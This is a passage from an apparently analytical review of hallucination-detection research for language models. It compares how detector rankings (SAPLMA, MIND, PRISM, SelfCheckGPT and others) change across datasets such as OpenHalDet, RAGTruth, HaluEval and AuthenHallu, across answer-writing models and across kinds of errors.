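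Kulkarni and colleagues also found weak correlations between metrics, but these correlations show whether two metrics score the same responses similarly, not whether a ranking carries over to another dataset. Agreement between metrics can also mislead. On two of the BEGIN sets, the correct verdicts of K-BertScore and another metric overlapped by more than 80% because both metrics flagged every response.

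### One labeling rule for 17 datasets

OpenHalDet allows a larger comparison. Li and colleagues had four models answer questions from 17 datasets, covering tasks from trivia to computer code, and GPT-4o mini labeled all the answers by the same rule. An answer was correct if it matched an acceptable reference answer, and hallucinated if it matched a known wrong answer or introduced fabricated facts. Li and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini any source text. They left out refusals.

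Their 16 detectors include two versions of SelfCheckGPT, so each ranking has 17 entries. These are the leaders by AUROC, as a percentage, on two sets of factual questions without a source (TriviaQA and TruthfulQA) and two tasks with one (RAGTruth and XSum, a set of news summaries):

| Answers by | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SelfCheckGPT, 92.0 | MIND, 77.3 | PRISM, 80.2 | PRISM, 67.7 |
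| Llama-3.2-3B | MIND, 86.0 | MIND, 75.3 | SAPLMA, 70.3 | SelfCheckGPT, 70.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | MIND, 89.5 | SAPLMA, 85.7 | MIND, 79.2 | MIND, 67.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | MIND, 88.6 | SEP, 79.0 | MIND, 83.7 | PRISM, 66.5 |

All the leaders except SelfCheckGPT are probes. SAPLMA and PRISM each finish in the top four in 14 of the 16 cases, and MIND does so in 12. They don't dominate every task. EigenScore ties for first on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to MBPP, a set of programming problems, but comes 14th on the same model's answers to TruthfulQA.

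The probes are consistent across datasets because Li and colleagues trained each one from scratch on every dataset, using 60% of the examples and their labels. A probe can learn whatever predicts each dataset's labels, while perplexity and semantic entropy use the same signal everywhere. The table shows that this way of building detectors works on many datasets, but not that a detector trained on one dataset works on another.

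If the kind of evidence behind the labels determined the ranking, the two question sets should agree with each other, and so should the two tasks with a source text. Spearman correlations calculated from the published scores don't show this:

| Answers by | TriviaQA and TruthfulQA (neither has a source) | RAGTruth and XSum (both have a source) | TriviaQA and RAGTruth (only one has a source) |
|---|---|---|---|
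| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

For all four models, the RAGTruth ranking is closer to the TriviaQA ranking than to the XSum ranking, though the difference is tiny for Llama-3.1-8B. Many XSum scores are near 50, so chance affects that ranking more than the others.

Changing the model that writes the answers can change the detector rankings as much as changing the dataset. The RAGTruth rankings for the two Qwen models correlate at 0.91, but those for the two Llama models correlate at only 0.25. The average across all six pairs of models is 0.45, although the task and the labeling rule stay the same. For comparison, the averages of the three columns in the table are 0.52, 0.41 and 0.57.

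This doesn't test RAGTruth's own definition, because the models wrote new answers to which the original annotators' labels no longer applied, and GPT-4o mini's rule doesn't cover true additions. Some of the published scores should also be treated with caution. HaloScope has exactly the same score for both Llama models on nine of the 17 datasets, which suggests a copying error. On HotpotQA, all the AUROCs for Qwen3-8B are multiples of 1/128, as they would be if the test had only 64 possible pairings of a hallucinated answer with a clean one. The leading score there, 96.9, could therefore rest on about eight answers of each kind.

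### One kind of error at a time

Researchers can remove many of these differences by writing the errors themselves. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) started with correct sentences such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438" and introduced one kind of error at a time. They changed the number, added a word such as "probably", paired the answer with another question, repeated the answer with conflicting numbers, or cut it short. They then ran every version through Llama-3.1-8B and used three measures of its internal activity as detectors.

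Two of the measures start from a table of similarities between the activations of an answer's *m* tokens. If λ₁ to λ_m are the eigenvalues of that table, which show how far the activations spread in different directions, and q_i is each eigenvalue's share of the total, then

hidden score = (1/m) × Σ log λ_i

matrix entropy = −Σ q_i log q_i

The third measure, the attention score, averages the logarithm of how much attention each token pays to itself. The table gives AUROCs for the most severe version of each error, with questions about math, history and counting combined:

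| Planted error | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.57 | 0.56 | **0.60** |
| Expression of doubt | **0.69** | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Answer to another question | 0.94 | 0.81 | **0.96** |
| Conflicting repetitions | 0.03 | **1.00** | 0.08 |
| Answer cut short | **0.83** | 0.39 | **0.83** |

Matrix entropy comes last on every kind of error except conflicting repetitions, where it is perfect. The other two measures fail there, and the hidden score, with an AUROC of 0.03, almost always ranks the clean answer as more suspicious. Reversing the score would fix this but ruin its results on the other errors.

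The AUROC for a mixture of errors is a weighted average of the rows' AUROCs, because every row uses the same clean answers. If a dataset contains only wrong numbers and conflicting repetitions, matrix entropy overtakes the attention score once repetitions make up about 4% of the errors. This figure is rough because Yeats and colleagues chose the best layer of the model separately for each score.

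The result shows that detector rankings can change when the kind of error changes, but answer length probably explains part of it. Matrix entropy is essentially the logarithm of eRank, whose maximum rises with the number of tokens. Repeating or truncating an answer therefore changes that maximum, whereas the other two measures divide by length. A different detector might lead on a dataset whose incoherent answers were not longer than its coherent ones.

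The leading detector also changes between subjects when the definition of hallucination stays the same. On wrong numbers in math, the hidden score and matrix entropy tie at 0.92, ahead of the attention score at 0.86. In history, the attention score leads at 0.75, ahead of the hidden score at 0.69 and matrix entropy at 0.56. When the subjects are combined, all three measures fall to 0.60 or below, because their usual values differ more between subjects than between right and wrong answers.

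Yeats and colleagues largely solved that problem by comparing each answer with six copies whose number they had raised or lowered by 1, 2 or 5. If *f* is the original answer's score, and μ and σ are the mean and spread of the copies' scores, the new score is

f* = (f − μ) / σ

For the smallest numerical errors, this raised the hidden score's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96 with the subjects combined. The method suits answers that contain a single number and is harder to apply to a paragraph.

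### How pooling tasks changes the order

Dubanowska and colleagues found a similar effect in RAGTruth. ReDeEP, a leading detector, compares how much a model draws on the supplied text with how much it draws on what it learned in training. Its AUROC on answers from Llama 2 7B was 0.73, but a rule that flagged every business description and nothing else scored 0.71.

The published results let us reconstruct that figure. They imply that 123 of the 150 business descriptions in the test set were hallucinated, but only 103 of the 300 other answers. The rule therefore catches 123 of 226 hallucinated answers (54.4%) and flags 27 of 224 clean ones (12.1%). For a yes-or-no detector,

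AUROC = 0.5 + (catch rate − false alarm rate) / 2

which gives 0.5 + (0.544 − 0.121)/2, or 0.71. The rule has learned which task produces more errors but can't tell a good business description from a bad one.

Dubanowska and colleagues compared ReDeEP with SAPLMA and three other detectors trained on the model's activations. One of these, the sparse-feature classifier, first breaks the activations into many simpler features.

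| Detector | Question answering | Business descriptions | Summaries | All tasks pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.690 | **0.656** | 0.638 | **0.795** |
| SAPLMA | 0.570 | 0.548 | 0.596 | 0.749 |
| ReDeEP | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| Sparse-feature classifier | **0.711** | 0.639 | 0.618 | 0.711 |
| Random forest | 0.682 | 0.523 | **0.641** | 0.699 |

SAPLMA scores 0.749 on the pooled data but no more than 0.6 on any single task. The pooled ranking has a Spearman correlation of −0.2 with the question answering ranking and −0.3 with the summary ranking. These correlations are imprecise because they cover only five detectors, but SAPLMA clearly ranks higher on the pooled data. The three tasks share annotators and labeling rules, so the change comes from mixing tasks with different error rates.

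The same problem could affect other pooled results. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detection methods on 600 answers from small models and found that the share of hallucinated answers differed 37-fold across three domains. The best pooled AUROC was 0.688, and a detector could gain part of such a score by recognizing the domain. Three of the methods tended to give correct answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones.

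When Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, the five pooled AUROCs lay between 0.48 and 0.55. SAPLMA had the highest, but leading has little practical value when the scores are so close to chance.

Such failures can occur without a change of definition. When the team trained logistic regression on one RAGTruth task, AUROCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.60 on that task and from 0.45 to 0.56 on another. The probes that do well in OpenHalDet might therefore lose their advantage if a developer trained them once and used them elsewhere.

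### When the prompt contains the answer

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue that much of the apparent progress in detection comes from how researchers build their tests. They evaluated 22 methods on six datasets, using either Llama-3.3-70B's activations or new samples from the model. They report that in four of the datasets, the prompt contained both a correct and a hallucinated answer.

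A baseline that doesn't use a language model tests how much the wording alone reveals. It represents each text by its words, giving more weight to rare ones, and measures how similar an answer is to the reference answer. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal dataset, 0.71 on a medical one and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

The paper's own probe, DRIFT, uses changes in activations between four layers. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but only 0.62 when Llama wrote its own answers to the questions, with no answer in the prompt. This drop is better evidence of the problem than the 0.98, because DRIFT has no direct access to the reference.

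The text baseline has access to the reference answer, which limits what its score shows. Its formula compares the hallucinated answer with the reference, and so gives one number per question. To rank answers, the baseline presumably compares each of them with the reference. A correct answer copied from the reference would then get a perfect similarity score, which would make it easy to identify. A detector could use the same shortcut only if its prompt also included the reference answer.

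Most of the other detectors didn't benefit from the shortcut. On HaluEval, SAPLMA scored 0.54 and MIND scored 0.48, while two of the methods that Hussain and Kantarcioglu designed scored 1.00. The shortcut therefore changes the ranking as well as raising scores. On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA's 0.75 is second only to the 0.87 of one of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's methods, a score they attribute to the shortcut.

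Researchers can also avoid the problem by keeping HaluEval's questions and having their models write new answers, as Li and colleagues did in OpenHalDet.

### HaluBench and RAGTruth

Hussain and Kantarcioglu base their main conclusions on HaluBench and RAGTruth, which they describe as sets of freely written answers. DRIFT scored 0.915 and SAPLMA 0.911 on HaluBench, but they scored only 0.47 and 0.46 on RAGTruth. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that all 22 methods fall between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their results table has two exceptions. PRISM scored 0.39, and a method that measures how activations vary across ten new answers scored 0.78. If the 0.78 is correct, that method leads on RAGTruth by a wide margin.

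Different definitions of hallucination probably don't explain the gap between the two datasets. RAGTruth labels whether a supplied text supports the response, and HaluBench seems to do the same. Dubanowska and colleagues list the paper that introduced HaluBench among the few studies of errors judged against a supplied context.

A more likely cause is who wrote the answers and how the errors arose. The answers in RAGTruth come from 2023 models, so Llama-3.3-70B can't have written them. Hussain and Kantarcioglu only ran it on those answers and recorded its activations. The same is probably true of HaluBench. The benchmark dates from 2024, but they also ran probes on it with newer models such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Their sample contains exactly 250 hallucinated and 250 clean answers, which would be unlikely if each model had written its own.

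The wording of HaluBench's answers also contains clues to which ones are hallucinated. The text baseline scored 0.77 there, compared with about 0.50 on freely written answers elsewhere in the paper. Some of the probes' success on HaluBench could therefore come from how its hallucinated answers are written. DRIFT still beats the baseline by 0.14, so the simple wording features that the baseline measures can't account for all of that success.

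The rankings from this study also don't track the datasets' definitions of hallucination. Across the 21 methods scored on all three datasets, the Spearman correlation is 0.51 between TruthfulQA (which labels truth) and HaluBench, but −0.29 between HaluBench and RAGTruth. The negative figure deserves little weight because nearly all the RAGTruth scores are close to chance. Sampling error alone would spread them by about 0.03 if the team used all 500 answers, or 0.06 if it used only the 100 set aside for testing.

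A transfer test gives similar evidence. After training on RAGTruth, DRIFT scored only 0.31 on HaluBench, ranking clean answers as more suspicious than hallucinated ones about 69% of the time. If both datasets label whether a text supports an answer, the pattern DRIFT learned must be something other than lack of support.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Researchers created many of the hallucinations in detection datasets by asking a model to produce them. In HaluEval's generated part, for example, ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers on request. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, argue that such errors differ from those people meet in ordinary use. They built the AuthenHallu dataset from 400 real conversations that took place in 2023, each with two questions and two answers.

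Annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers (31.4%). Of these, 157 conflicted with facts, 85 with the user's request and 9 with other parts of the conversation. Counting conflicts with the user's request makes this definition broader than most. For example, when a user asked how to make amphetamine, the model described the drug instead, and the annotators labeled the answer a hallucination even though it contained no factual errors. On the 200 conversations that all three annotators labeled, agreement was moderate (Fleiss's kappa of 0.591).

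Six LLM judges then looked for hallucinations in the 800 answers:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B | **63.3%** | 64.5% | **63.9%** |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53.9% | **72.1%** | 61.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.9% | 49.8% | 51.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.4% | 49.0% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.9% | 45.8% | 50.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.0% | 27.9% | 38.5% |

Flagging every answer would give an F1 of 47.8%, well above Mistral-7B's score and only three points below Llama-3.3-70B's. All six judges are much weaker than the best models of 2026, so the scores don't show how hard the dataset is for current systems. Ren and colleagues didn't run the judges on a dataset of planted errors, so their results can't show whether the judges rank differently on natural errors than on planted ones.

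Some evidence on that question comes from comparing *PARALLAX* with OpenHalDet. Both include results for Llama-3.3-70B on HaluEval and TruthfulQA, and nine of their detectors are the same or nearly so. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used the datasets' stored answers, while Li and colleagues had Llama write its own. These are the AUROCs for six of the nine:

| Detector | HaluEval, stored answers | HaluEval, new answers | TruthfulQA, stored answers | TruthfulQA, new answers |
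|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.80 | **0.75** | 0.81 |
| PRISM | 0.51 | **0.83** | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| MIND | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.53 | **0.83** |
| Self-evaluation | **0.55** | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| HaloScope | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Across all nine detectors, the rankings from stored and new answers have a Spearman correlation of only 0.14 on HaluEval and 0.24 on TruthfulQA. So even knowing both the dataset and the model isn't enough to determine how the detectors rank.

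Planted errors are only one possible reason the rankings differ. The two teams also implemented some detectors differently. For instance, Li and colleagues trained MIND on hallucination labels, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained it on labels derived from the model's uncertainty. In addition, many of the scores on stored HaluEval answers are near chance, so their order is partly noise.

SAPLMA's results on RAGTruth vary just as widely between studies. It scored 0.46 when Llama-3.3-70B read other models' answers, and between 0.55 and 0.60 on each task when Llama 2 7B read its own. In OpenHalDet, where four newer models wrote and read their own answers, it scored between 0.70 and 0.78. A probe may work better on the model that wrote the answer, because that model's activations could reflect its uncertainty while writing. But OpenHalDet also used GPT-4o mini's labels instead of the human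 annotators' labels, so the three results don't isolate this effect.

### The same outputs under two definitions

To isolate the effect of the definition, researchers need to label the same outputs for both truth and support, then score the same detectors against each set of labels. None of these cross-dataset studies does this. Yeats and colleagues come closest, but they change the errors instead of relabeling a fixed set of outputs.

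Maynez and colleagues used the right design in 2020, and their six measures ranked in almost the same order under both definitions, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.99. But this was a weak test, because the two definitions rarely disagreed about the summaries in the study.

The HALLMARK citation experiment and the switch from ROUGE to an LLM judge also kept the outputs fixed, but neither compared checking whether outputs are true with checking whether they are supported.

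A modern version of the 2020 experiment could start with RAGTruth, whose annotators marked additions that may be true. Fact-checkers would need to settle which of those are true and find the false statements that answers copied from their sources. Researchers could then run an entailment model, an automated fact-checker with web access, an uncertainty-based detector and a probe on the same answers. They would need to train the probe on each set of labels and also test it on the other set. Otherwise, a probe could lead under both definitions simply because the researchers had retrained it.
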